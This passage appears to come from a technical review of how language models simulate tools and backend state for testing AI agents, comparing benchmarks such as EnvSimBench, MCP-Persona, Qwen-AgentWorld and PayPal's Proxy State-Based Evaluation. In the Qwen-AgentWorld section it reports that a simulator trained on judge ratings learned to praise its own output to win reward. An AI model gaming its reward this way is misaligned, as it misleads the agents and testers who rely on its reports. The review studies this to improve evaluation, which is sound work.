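Liu and colleagues suggest that models with badly formatted responses may be safer simulators because their errors are more visible. That seems doubtful outside a benchmark. Testers can see a mismatch only if they have the real response to compare, and then they would have little need for the simulator.

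### Why the models get changes wrong

Models often leave out side effects. When a call with three or more changes should have added something new to the state, such as a log entry, 68% to 79% of the models' wrong answers omitted it. For example, returning a piece of equipment updates four fields and creates a log entry. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed one field and the log entry. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right and added the entry, but gave it the wrong identifier.

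Other values exist only once the code runs. For example, the tool that verifies a login code stores the time of verification, which no model can infer from the tool's source code or the old state. Values like this appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Some models left the field out, and others filled in a plausible time.

Models also replace the tool's rules with their own expectations. Four of them gave the returned equipment the same plausible status, but that status wasn't in the code. In another environment, an agent submitted three valid wildlife observations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although latitudes such as 38.75 are valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, when they were more than eleven days apart.

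These mistakes matter most for a tester because they change what the agent does next. An agent whose valid request fails may try something else or give up, and its score will then reflect a rule that exists only in the simulation.

### How much the scoring exaggerates

Exact matching makes the models look worse than they would in many tests. On the login-code call, Qwen3.5-397B found all five entries that had to change, but its verification time was 34 seconds off, so the whole state counted as wrong. An error of 34 seconds would rarely matter to an agent unless something was about to expire. A simulator with a clock could also fill in the time itself.

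These values explain only part of the drop. Even if every failure involving such a value counted as a success, GPT-5.4, the best of the six models for which Liu and colleagues give this breakdown, would get only about 42% of calls with three or more changes right.

Lin and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern with *ScratchWorld*, a benchmark that gives partial credit. They had seven models predict what happens in projects written in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. The main score gives credit for each changed field that a model both names and computes correctly. On the simpler, synthetic projects, the best score was 30.0% when models saw only the state and 55.4% when they also saw the full program. Seeing the program's rules helped every model a great deal, but none could apply them reliably.

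Lin and Zhang also show that a high score can hide the problem. On long synthetic runs, a predictor that always answered "no change" got 91.4% of all fields right, since most fields stay the same from one step to the next. On single steps that changed something, it scored zero on the changed fields. The same caution applies to high fidelity scores for other simulators. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), for instance, reports 97.1% state fidelity for a web-environment simulator that calls a language model at every step. If that figure counts unchanged fields, the simulator could still get many changes wrong.

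Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of high score in *Simulate to Generalize*. They had a language model simulate 65 invented applications, such as a food-delivery service, to produce training data for agents. A language-model judge then reviewed 26,716 simulated responses from successful sessions and accepted 96.0%. It accepted 88.7% of 469 responses to lookups whose answers depended on an earlier change.

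This is compatible with EnvSimBench, because the judge checked only whether each response fitted the tool's description and the session so far. The applications have no real counterparts, so a simulated shopping cart can hold anything as long as its contents stay consistent. The simulator also had its own judge, which sent faulty responses back for correction.

### Reasoning and training

The drop remains when the models reason before answering. With reasoning on, Config Match stayed at 99% to 100% when nothing changed and ranged from 19% to 25% when something did. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% in the latter case, but the other six models' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

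Reasoning helped much more in *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026). The models read the code of a small Python service, such as a bank ledger or a rate limiter, and a record of past calls. They also learn of one change to the service's code or stored data. They then predict the service's responses to 40 further calls, and Zhang mainly scores the responses that the change alters. When the prompt included the correct answers to recent calls, reasoning raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy on the altered responses from 62% to 81%.

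The two results may differ because Zhang scores responses, while Config Match scores the whole state. In EnvSimBench, too, reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's Feedback Match on state-changing calls from 73% to 86%, but its Config Match barely changed. Zhang's services are also deterministic, so their responses contain no unpredictable timestamps. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer logical errors.

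Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 examples from environments outside the benchmark. The fine-tuned model reached an overall Config Match of 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. On state-changing calls alone, it got about 27% right, compared with 23%.

The gains came almost entirely from calls with one to four changes. The small model scored 2% on calls with five changes and 12% on calls with seven or more, where GLM-5 scored 28%. A version trained only on state-changing calls had a slightly higher overall Config Match, at 47.5%, but got every response wrong on calls that changed nothing.

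Liu and colleagues report that replacing the larger models in EnvScaler's pipeline for generating environments with the small model cut costs by more than 90%. They also report that the number of environments that passed the pipeline's quality check rose from 191 to 204, but acknowledge that this check is partly circular, because it favours environments like those in the training data.

### Missing data and wrong logic, measured separately

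Most simulators have neither the backend state nor the code, and they face a different problem with lookups. According to *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), simulators that rely on a prompt alone fail mainly by inventing records, such as an account that doesn't exist. Later responses build on the invented record.

Zhang's experiment gives an idea of how much knowing the state helps. Four models predicted 54% to 62% of the altered responses exactly when the prompt contained the correct answers to recent calls, and 23% to 29% when it didn't. With their own earlier predictions in the prompt instead, the models got 25% to 33% exactly right and typically made their first mistake at the second or third call. At most 1.2% of these 40-call sequences were entirely correct.

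So the models got about 40% of the altered responses wrong even with good information, and their accuracy fell by roughly another 30 points without it. These two effects can't be cleanly separated, because the information sometimes reveals an answer that the model can copy. The models could also, in principle, have worked out the state from the code and the earlier calls, whereas a model can't work out an airline's bookings, such as who holds booking QX4T7M, by reasoning alone.

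In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied simulators that lack such records. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to predict responses from StableToolBench's web services. None matched a single response exactly, with or without three worked examples in the prompt. Some of these failures must be due to wording, but a model that has never seen a service's records could hardly do well. Two smaller models the team fine-tuned on recorded responses matched about 49%.

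Their experiment with WebShop, a simulated shopping site, tests the remedy more directly. An agent shopped on a language model's imitation of the site, and the team then replayed its actions on the original. When GPT-4o was the agent, these replays succeeded only 56% as often as its sessions on the original site, mainly because the imitation couldn't reproduce the site's varied search results. When sessions on the imitation started from real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

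That strongly supports keeping lookups real, at least on a site like this one. But WebShop hardly tests state changes, because the purchase ends the session and the agent never has to deal with its consequences.

Wrong logic can do as much damage as missing data. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted 100 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. It completed 93% in the real game and 97% when a prompted language model simulated the game. When the researchers replayed the actions from the simulated sessions in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded.

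In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the real game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the object was in place and kept its later replies consistent with that mistake, so the agent finished the task in a state the real game never reached. A tester who saw only the simulated score would have thought the agent was slightly better than it was, when almost none of its solutions worked.

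Long and colleagues' own simulator uses rules and examples drawn from 40 recorded sessions and keeps an explicit record of the current state. With it, the agent completed 88% of the tasks in simulation, and 85% succeeded on replay. The two rates were now close, partly because the simulator rejected commands that the real game would reject. In SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, success on replay improved less, from 45% to 60%.

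### What this means for the hybrid setup

Simulated lookups drift in practice mainly because the simulator is missing data, and running the lookups for real removes this problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend the hybrid setup for this reason, noting that Gecko's simulated flights and bookings may differ from those in an airline's database. But the hybrid setup still simulates the tools that change state, which are the ones models simulate worst.

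EnvSimBench also tested simulators under unusually favourable conditions, giving them the complete state and the tool's code. A tester who had both could run the code on a copy of the state instead of using a language model. In a hybrid test, the simulator typically has only the tool's description and whatever the agent's lookups have returned. It may have the booking's fare and status but not the code that calculates the refund or the other records that a cancellation changes.

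Business systems can have many such hidden effects. *World of Workflows* (2026) tested models in an environment built on the business platform ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. One change in this environment can set off others across several databases, and the models consistently failed to predict these effects.

An all-simulated setup has the same trouble with changes and also lacks the real data, so this difficulty is not a reason to simulate the lookups too. The harm from a wrong state depends on what happens after the change. If cancelling a booking is the agent's last step and the scorer checks only that it made the right call, an error in the simulated record may not matter. But if the agent then has to report the refund or rebook the customer, it needs the correct result of the cancellation.

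## MCP-Persona and Qwen-AgentWorld: simulators checked against recorded tool behaviour

The hybrid setup works only if a test can reach the real data. It often can't reach messages, calendars and documents, because they are in people's private accounts. Two projects from 2026 simulate tools that use such data, along with other tools, and check the simulations against records of what the real tools returned. *MCP-Persona* simulates the tools with code, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a trained language model.

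### Why personal applications are hard to test live

An agent that schedules a meeting in Lark, an office suite with chat and calendars, has to log in to a user's account. *MCP-Persona* lists three obstacles to testing agents this way: testers have to get access to private data and set up each account by hand, privacy concerns limit what they can collect and share, and accounts for many different users are hard to keep stable enough for a fair comparison. Using real tools only for lookups would leave all three obstacles in place, since reading a person's messages takes the same login as replying to them and exposes the same private data.

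Testers can open their own accounts, but an empty account doesn't test an agent well. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user wants a colleague called Zhao to host a meeting. The calendar tool requires Zhao's internal user ID, so the agent first has to look it up by phone number. Weaker models often skip this step and pass the phone number or an invented ID instead. A simulator that accepted the phone number would hide the mistake.

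### From recorded calls to working code

The benchmark covers 12 personal applications, including Slack, Instagram, Notion and Gmail. Agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The team first connected the real applications to test accounts to record how they behaved. Human annotators wrote valid calls for every tool and saved the real responses. In a valid call, for example, an ID had to refer to something that existed.

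A language model then altered these calls to make them fail, using wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range numbers or contradictory parameters. The team ran these on the real applications too, because documentation often omits hidden restrictions and the way a tool reports errors. A second language model checked that each error matched the fault in the call and discarded unexpected failures. The recordings therefore include the applications' responses to bad requests but, like MirrorAPI's training data, no outages.

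The simulators also needed a backend state, so annotators used the fields in the recorded calls to work out how each application organises its data. In Lark, for instance, a user has calendars and each calendar has events. A language model wrote code to load, search, change and save data in this form.

Finally, the model received each tool's input format, examples of successful and failed calls, and the data-handling code, and wrote a Python program to imitate the tool. Given the current state and a call, the program returns a response and an updated state. For a request to add an event, for example, the program first checks that the calendar exists. If it does, the program saves the event and returns a response with the same nested fields as Lark's. If not, it returns an error modelled on the recorded ones. Later lookups read the event from the saved data, so no language model has to keep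 track of it.

### How closely the Lark tools matched

To test the simulated tools, the team took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 of which the real Lark had accepted and 25 of which it had rejected. They repeated each call on the simulated tools and on a baseline simulator written from documentation alone. A language-model judge decided whether each response was a success, because real servers sometimes return an error code inside a response flagged as successful. The last four rows of the table compare the text of the real and simulated responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

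| Measure | Documentation only | Code from recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Invalid calls rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Same outcome as the real Lark | 58% | 94% |
| F1 | 53.3% | 93.8% |
| TF-IDF (gives rare words more weight) | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE (share of the real text reproduced) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
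| METEOR (also counts synonyms and word order) | 0.32 | 0.87 |

F1 combines the share of accepted calls that were valid with the share of valid calls that the simulator accepted. A simulator that ran no checks and accepted every call would have an F1 of 66.7% on this test, so the baseline did worse than that by this measure.

The baseline rejected more than half of the valid calls, which the team attributes to restrictions it made up. It also accepted eight invalid calls, which the team considers the more harmful error. Its text scores were low because it wrote generic error messages where Lark returns specific codes. The difference matters when the code is the agent's only clue about what to correct.

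The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the 94% is a rough figure. It comes from 50 calls to 14 tools, an average of fewer than four per tool, and its 95% interval runs from about 84% to 98%. The team doesn't report keeping these 50 calls separate from the ones used to write the code, and any overlap would inflate the result. The test also covers only 14 of the benchmark's 78 personal tools.

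Even at this level, errors accumulate over several calls. The reference solution to one of the benchmark's tasks has seven Lark calls. If the simulator accepted each valid call with probability 0.92, independently of the others, it would accept all seven only 56% of the time.

The comparison also covers only responses, so it can't show whether the code ever returns a correct response but leaves the wrong state, which Liu and colleagues found language models often do. One way to check would be to run a lookup after each change on both the real and the simulated tool, and compare the results.

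### Rebuilding the starting state

Before repeating each call, the team inferred from the recording what data Lark must have held at the time, and loaded that data into the simulator. They call this context reconstruction. For example, if Lark successfully added an event to a calendar, the calendar must have existed. Without this step, a missing calendar would make a correct program look faulty. EnvSimBench gets the same effect by giving models the state directly.

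Context reconstruction makes the biggest difference for lookups. If a recorded call listed the messages in a chat, the simulator can match the response only if it already has those messages, and their obvious source is the recorded response. The simulator then only has to select and format an answer already in its data. That is a fair test of the simulator, but if a tester's agent opens a different chat, there is no recorded response from which to reconstruct the messages.

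It is also hard to tell whether a rebuilt state is complete. Recordings contain tool responses, not full snapshots, so there is no true state to compare with. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which rebuilds the working environments of coding agents, therefore checks whether repeating the original calls gives the recorded results. This check is sensible but covers only the data those calls touched. If the original agent looked up booking QX4T7M and cancelled it, a rebuilt airline database containing only that booking would pass, but an agent that searched for a later flight before cancelling would find none.

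For its actual tasks, *MCP-Persona* avoids the problem by inventing the accounts. The team filled them with generated text, random IDs, values from fixed lists, and real posts with the users' details masked, then wrote tasks to fit. No data is missing, because there is no real account to match. Invented accounts work well for comparing agents (the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged only 38.7%), but they can't show how an agent would handle one company's real calendars.

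### Partial credit for plausible data

For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team at Alibaba trained two language models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models simulate seven kinds of software: MCP tools, web search, command lines, coding tools, Android apps, websites and desktop programs.

The team tested the simulators on 2,170 steps from real agent sessions. At each step, the simulator receives the session so far, including the real earlier responses, and writes the next response. GPT-5.2 compares the simulated response with the real one and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness. The average of these ratings is converted to a score from 0 to 100.

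The judge compares them more strictly when the simulator could have known the correct output. If the agent wrote a file earlier in the session, a later command to read it must return exactly that text. For data that existed before the session and never appeared in it, such as the version of an installed program, a plausible value is enough. Timestamps and process numbers need only a valid format and range. Under the judge's instructions for MCP tools, objective facts must match exactly, but private or session-specific data, such as generated IDs and file paths, need only be valid and realistic.

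These rules are reasonable, because no simulator could guess the right values, and marking them all wrong would make a good simulator look bad. Context reconstruction handles missing data by supplying it, while these rules reduce or waive the penalty for lacking it. For a tester without the data, the second approach is riskier. The judge has to decide which category each value belongs to, and a customer's fare could be classed as private data or not. If the judge classes it as private, a simulator can report that the fare is refundable when really only the tax is, and lose few or no marks.

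| Simulator | All seven kinds | MCP tools | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, 397 billion | 58.7 | 68.2 | 37.8 |
| The same base model without this training | 54.7 | 68.3 | 30.8 |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, 35 billion | 56.4 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| The same base model without this training | 47.7 | 57.9 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 70.1 | 37.3 |

The training clearly helped overall, but it did not improve the larger model's results on MCP tools. The lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point, too small to mean much. Every simulator did worst on web search, where the content keeps changing and the judge's instructions are strict about facts.

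An average of five ratings also hides which of them is weak. All three judge models the team tried rated factual accuracy lowest. They ranked the simulators almost identically, but some gave higher scores than others, so a score of 58.7 is useful for comparing simulators and has little meaning on its own.

Judges' ratings can also be unreliable. The team used similar ratings as the reward in training, and the simulator learned to add praise for itself to its responses, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. The team countered this with rule-based checks and tighter instructions for the judge. In a test of an agent, the agent would take such a remark as confirmation that its action had worked, even if it hadn't.

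### Stricter scoring

The Qwen team also wrote automatic checks for cases with a clear right answer, such as whether a simulator returns an error for an invalid call. GPT-5.4 came first with 72.9%, and the larger *Qwen-AgentWorld* model came fourth with 67.1%. On invalid calls to MCP tools, GPT-5.4 passed 84.5% of the checks and the Qwen model passed 75.7%.

*GlobeBench* is even stricter. Its developers executed every action on fixed software to get the correct result, and a response fails if a single value is wrong. Each item's history contains the facts needed to answer it. The smaller *Qwen-AgentWorld* passed 14.5% of the 1,632 items, and the best of the 20 models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 49.6%. The models averaged 43.5% on items where the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% where its effects spread to things it didn't name. Nearly all the items in the second group are long artificial sessions,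 so their length and all-or-nothing scoring may explain part of the drop.

Most of the failures by several of the strongest models were well-formatted responses that gave the wrong state. GPT-6 Astra and four others returned valid JSON, a standard data format, at least 99% of the time when an item called for it.

How a simulator is scored can matter more than which simulator is used. Long and colleagues applied the Qwen team's five ratings to three of EnvScaler's simulated services, and a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 77 and 89. EnvSimBench's calls also came from EnvScaler's environments, yet none of the seven large models tested on them got more than a quarter of the changed states right. The models and calls were different, but much of the gap is probably because the ratings gave partial credit for a response, while EnvSimBench required an exact state.

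Giving Long and colleagues' simulator three recorded sessions raised the score for the shopping service from 77.3 to 85.4. But the simulator can mark an old record as a guide to format only, because one customer's session may show how a response is laid out without showing what is in another customer's account.

### Using these scores without the real data

Suppose an airline's tester has the documentation and some recorded sessions but no access to the booking database. A simulator as good as the Lark one could still show whether the agent supplies the right arguments, finds a field deep inside a response, and recovers when the tool rejects a call. An invented passenger is good enough for these checks, provided the simulator keeps the details consistent between calls.

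It would be much less useful for testing whether the agent makes the right decision about a real customer. If the simulator held the relevant record for 60% of lookups and handled 94% of those correctly, it would get about 56% of all lookups right, since an invented record would hardly ever match the real one. The 94% figure doesn't reflect this because it covers only lookups where the simulator has the record.

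A plausibility score can favour the worse simulator. When a simulator lacks a booking that the real tool would return, "not found" is an easier error to notice than an invented passenger and fare. But the Qwen team's instructions for MCP tools require the type of response to match the real one, so "not found" loses marks, and the invented booking may lose fewer.

Invented facts do less harm in training. The Qwen team trained search agents in entirely fictional worlds, each built around a database of 300 to 500 rows, and the smaller agent's score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3. With MCP tools, training in the simulator brought little or no benefit until the team gave the simulator detailed instructions on how to respond. The team attributes the earlier poor results to the simulator's lack of grounding, but the instructions also made it return deliberate errors and incomplete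 results, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A tester with recorded sessions can measure how much missing data lowers the simulator's score by running the recorded calls twice, once with the state rebuilt and once with only the data the simulator will have in the actual test. If the score falls from 94% to 60%, better code won't help much, and the tester needs more of the real data. Real lookups are one way to get it, if the tester has access. The simulated state-changing tools could then start from the records those lookups return, which is close to the condition under which the Lark simulator scored 94%.

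## Proxy State-Based Evaluation: simulation with the facts fixed in advance

A tester who can't reach the real data can invent all of it and write it down before the test starts. MCP-Persona did this using simulators written in code. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026) do it with language models alone in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, and call their method Proxy State-Based Evaluation.

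If the backend is code, a tester can read the database at the end of a session and see whether the agent did the job, whichever calls it made along the way. But AppWorld, a benchmark that works this way, took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months to build. Chuang and colleagues wanted to keep the final check without building the database.

### One scenario from start to finish

Each test starts from a scenario file. In one of them, a customer called Sarah Cook is looking for running shoes.

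| Part of the file | Content | Models that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| User's goal | Find white running shoes in size 10 that her balance covers, add money if it doesn't, and buy nothing yet | User simulator, judge |
| User facts | Her name, email address and shoe preferences; she always adds $200 at a time | User simulator, judge |
| System facts | A balance of $100, no past purchases, a valid source of funds, and three products for sale | Tool simulator, state tracker, judge |
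| Expected final state | A balance of $300 and still no purchases | Judge |
| Expected agent behaviour | Show her no shoes, because all the running shoes cost more than her $100 balance | Judge |

A successful session would go roughly as follows. One language model plays Sarah and makes the request. The agent asks the account tool for her balance, and a second model, the tool simulator, reads the system facts and returns $100. The agent then searches the shop and finds white running shoes for $139. The shop also has training shoes for $89, which she could afford but didn't ask for. The agent asks the account tool to add $200, and the simulator confirms, because the file lists a valid source of funds. A third model, the state tracker, changes the recorded balance to $300. At the end, a judge compares the final state and the agent's messages with the file.

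After every call, the tracker works out the state again from the whole session so far, since updating the previous state each time might let errors build up. It counts a change only if the tool's response indicates success. The tool simulator bases its next answer on the system facts, the tracked state and the agent's new request.

The last row of the table is odd because, once the agent has added $200, Sarah can afford the $139 shoes she asked to see. Perhaps the rule applies only before the top-up, but a judge who took it literally would fail a helpful agent. There is no real account or shop to check the rule against.

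### How often the simulated tools made things up

The team wrote 208 scenarios, kept 51 for testing, and ran each of those ten times. A separate judge looked for tool hallucinations, which the paper defines as information that neither the system facts nor the agent's request supports. It found them in 1.33% of sessions, which is low, especially for a rate measured per session rather than per response. The simulated customers contradicted their own facts or goal in 0.67% of sessions.

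The next experiment shows how much this depends on the scenario file. The team randomly deleted a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the system facts, and tool hallucinations rose steadily as more facts were removed. Hallucinations by the simulated customers rose in the same way when user facts were deleted. So the simulators rarely invent things when someone has already written down whatever the agent might ask about, which takes a lot of careful work.

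A simulator that isn't allowed to invent facts can also leave gaps. In the paper's sample session, the shop tool returned shoes with prices, ratings and stock levels but gave "n/a" for the seller's name and the product link, so the agent had to tell the customer that these details were missing. A real shop would normally supply both, although omitting them isn't a hallucination.

To check the model judges, two experts labelled 50 sessions. Both experts and the judge agreed on 94.7% of sessions for each of the two kinds of hallucination, but on only 82.7% for whether the agent had completed the goal, the label that decides its score. These figures count only sessions where all three agreed, so the judge may have agreed with each expert more often. The paper's summary reports agreement above 90% between people and the model judges, which may be based on the average of the three figures, 90.7%.

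The 94.7% figure also makes the hallucination rate less certain. In about 5% of the sessions, four times the reported rate, at least one of the three disagreed about whether a tool had hallucinated. The true rate could therefore be several per cent, which would still be fairly low.

### Few inventions but many wrong states

In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues found that large models got the new state exactly right on at most 23% of state-changing calls. This seems to conflict with the results above, but both can be true because the tasks and measures are so different.

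Sarah's account consists of a balance, a list of purchases and a source of funds. Adding $200 changes only one number, because the scenario's author left out log entries, timestamps and hidden business rules, which models most often got wrong in EnvSimBench.

The hallucination rate also excludes many errors that an exact comparison would catch. Suppose the account tool still reports a balance of $100 after the top-up. That is wrong, but the paper's definition doesn't count it as a hallucination, because the system facts contain a balance of $100. The definition doesn't count leaving out a side effect either.

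Chuang and colleagues checked the tracked state directly on a small sample. Three people examined 50 states, each recorded just after a tool call, and judged 92% of them correct (95% interval about 81% to 97%). This is far better than 23%, but people may overlook small errors that a script would catch. The sample may also include lookups, which only require the tracker to leave the state unchanged. If half of the calls were lookups and the tracker got all of those right, it would have been right on 84% of the changes.

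Errors in the state affect later responses. When the team replaced the tracker's model with the weaker GPT-4o, tool hallucinations rose from 1.33% to 3.61% of sessions. The judge can only record a success, a failure due to the user or a failure due to the agent, so the agent may get the blame if a wrong tool response ruins a session.

### The ordering of models

The models rank much as one would expect. GPT-5 completed 85.8% of the goals at its highest reasoning setting and 80.5% at its lowest, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 76.1%, and GPT-4o mini came last with 59.8%. The team then changed the models that run the test. In the table, "simulators" includes the state tracker, and the last agent is a version of Qwen3-30B that the team fine-tuned on GPT-5's successful sessions.

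| Agent | GPT-5o as simulators and judge | GPT-5 as simulators, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as simulators and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |

All three versions of the test put the five agents in the same order, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular simulator. But the scores do depend on the simulators. The last two columns use the same judge and scenarios, yet changing the simulators raised every agent's score by 5 to 11 points. The difficulty of the test can therefore change even when the facts are fixed. The change could come from the simulated customers as well as from the tools.

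Ranking very different models sensibly is also easier than choosing reliably between similar ones. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured this with 25 agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose tools run on code, so each session has a checkable result. A language-model judge that read the agents' conversations with simulated customers ranked the agents almost as the checked results did (a correlation of 0.94). But when two agents' true success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs, compared with under 1% when the rates were far apart. Companies usually have to choose between similar candidates, such as two versions of a prompt.

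The same study supports giving the judge information about the outcome, as Chuang and colleagues do. Of the conversations that people rated as satisfying without knowing whether the task had succeeded, 57.5% had failed, about the same rate as in the whole sample. A model judge that could read the goal and the tool calls did much better, as 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all those it judged.

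### A benchmark built from customer calls

The PayPal scenarios are entirely synthetic, but the customer-support benchmark from October 2026, *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, takes its workflows from real transcripts. A team at the communications company Dialpad collected about 350,000 transcripts from ten industries and grouped the human agents' actions into 858 workflows, such as rescheduling a service visit. Automatic filtering and expert review reduced these to 80. A language model then wrote scenarios for the remaining workflows, with invented customers and records.

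A language model simulates the 281 tools, and it also receives the scenario's state and the conversation so far. It needs both because a tool's correct response often depends on the customer's situation and on what the agent has already done, so fixed responses wouldn't work. The team ruled out live tools, partly to protect real customers' data. Testers can make the simulated tools fail on purpose, which few of the simulators described so far allow.

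The team checked these simulated tools indirectly. GPT-5.5 acted as the agent in 1,800 candidate scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the resulting conversations, looking for contradictions between the tools' responses and the agent's claims, among other things. The team kept the top 500 scenarios in which GPT-5.5 had produced a successful conversation. This should remove most scenarios that a faulty tool made impossible, but it also removes any that were too hard for GPT-5.5. The paper reports no comparison with live tools' responses and acknowledges that its tools "remain simulations".

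The team tested 17 models, and five language models judged each conversation. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 45.0% of scenarios on average, followed by GPT-5.4 mini with 38.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 35.9%. All five judges ranked these three in the same order, but their scores differed widely. GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge. There were no human verdicts to show which judge was most accurate.

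The judges' agreement on the ranking doesn't show whether the simulated tools were accurate, because all five judges read the same conversations with the same simulated responses. One of their instructions partly protects the agent when a simulated tool leaves something out, though not when it returns something false. If success depends on a fact that no tool returned, the judge shouldn't mark the agent down for its tool use or for how it followed the workflow.

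Simple automatic checks were a poor substitute for the judges. A script tested whether the agent had called the required tools, recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. Ministral 8B passed this check in 86.8% of scenarios, but the judges passed it in only 10.8%.

### Drift from what?

Sarah Cook has no real account, so her simulated balance can only be compared with the scenario file. The simulators drift very little from that file, and anyone with a transcript can check this.

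So it makes little sense to ask how much a simulator drifts without choosing a reference. Two gaps matter to a tester, one between the simulated responses and the scenario, and another between the scenario and the production system. Writing the facts down in advance narrows only the first.

For many tests, the first gap is the important one. Suppose an airline wants to know whether its agent promises refunds on fares that refund only the airport tax. An invented booking with clearly stated fare rules works as well for this as a real one, and in some ways better. The tester can write fifty such bookings, including rare kinds, without exposing any passenger's data, and the tools don't have to exist yet. The best argument for simulating everything is that lookups and changes then draw on the same record. A balance lookup after Sarah's top-up should return $300, but if the lookup were real and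 the top-up simulated, it would still return $100.

But the file can be wrong, as Sarah's may be, and then a simulator that follows it exactly leads to a wrong verdict. Benchmarks with coded backends have this problem too. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 496 verdicts from four well-known tool-calling benchmarks and found that 92 of them were wrong. Some of the errors came from incorrect expected answers in benchmarks that use no model judge. A scenario file is at least short enough for a second person to read before the test.

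The file can also make the task too easy. Sarah's shop has three products, so her agent will almost certainly find the right one. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured this effect with documents instead of simulated tools. Hua and Lian rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records and gave agents eight tasks, either with everything the employee could see (775 files for some roles) or with typically nine items chosen by an expert. Agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria with all the material and 76.7% with the expert's selection, mainly because they found the necessary evidence more often with the selection.

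The selection also changed the comparison between agents. Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 fell from 14.2 points to 7.7, apparently because much of its advantage came from finding things. Using a different expert's selection for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks from one company. A scenario's author makes the same kind of choice when deciding which facts to include.

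### Do the scores predict production?

Neither PayPal's paper nor Dialpad's compares its scores with results from real customers. One reason to doubt that the two would match is that simulated customers are more helpful than real ones. PayPal's default customer gives all the details at once and interacts efficiently, so that most failures are the agent's fault. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users volunteered more information and objected less when things went wrong. At Nubank, customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones.

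The best available evidence on prediction comes from that Nubank study, whose simulator resembles PayPal's. The model that plays each customer also answers the agent's tool calls, using invented account data for that customer. Among the four versions of Alcobaça and colleagues' card-delivery agent, the simulation correctly identified the best and worst but swapped the middle two, with a correlation of 0.74. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four versions would do at least as well one time in six.

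A simpler simulator did much worse. The team prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customer and, separately, the tools. It had the same kinds of background material but no planned course for each conversation. The version that was best in production came last in this simulator. A strong model with good documentation is evidently not enough, although four versions are too few to show which part of the better simulator explains its better result.

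Nubank also tried two of its choices on real customers. A new agent developed with the simulator's help raised the share of sessions resolved without human support by 4.9 percentage points over the agent it replaced, though it also handled a wider range of requests. The team later used simulation to pick a different language model for the new agent, and the share rose by another 8.8 points. These substantial gains show that simulation can lead to good decisions, but not that it picked the best candidates, because the ones it rejected were never tried on customers.

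## Gecko on τ²-bench: real lookups, simulated changes

PayPal's simulated tools rarely lack data, because the scenario's author has already invented it. Zhang and colleagues presented *Gecko* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In their main experiment on customer-service tasks, lookups instead reach an existing database, and Gecko simulates only the tools that change something. They also ran one agent with both kinds of tool simulated, which allows a direct comparison between the hybrid and all-simulated setups.

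Gecko lets an agent rehearse a task before doing it with real tools, and the scores measure how much the rehearsal helps. They are only indirect evidence about whether a tester could trust the same simulated tools to grade an agent.

### How Gecko handles a call

When a shop's agent calls a tool such as cancel_pending_order, fixed rules first check the call against the tool's specification and reject it if an argument is missing, unknown, out of range or of the wrong type. A small language model then looks for values that have the right type but make no sense, such as "Seattle" for a country. On single-call tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), these checks accepted every correct call and caught every malformed one. They caught only 63% to 71% of the nonsensical values, depending on the model, probably in part because the model is prompted to accept a value when in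 doubt.

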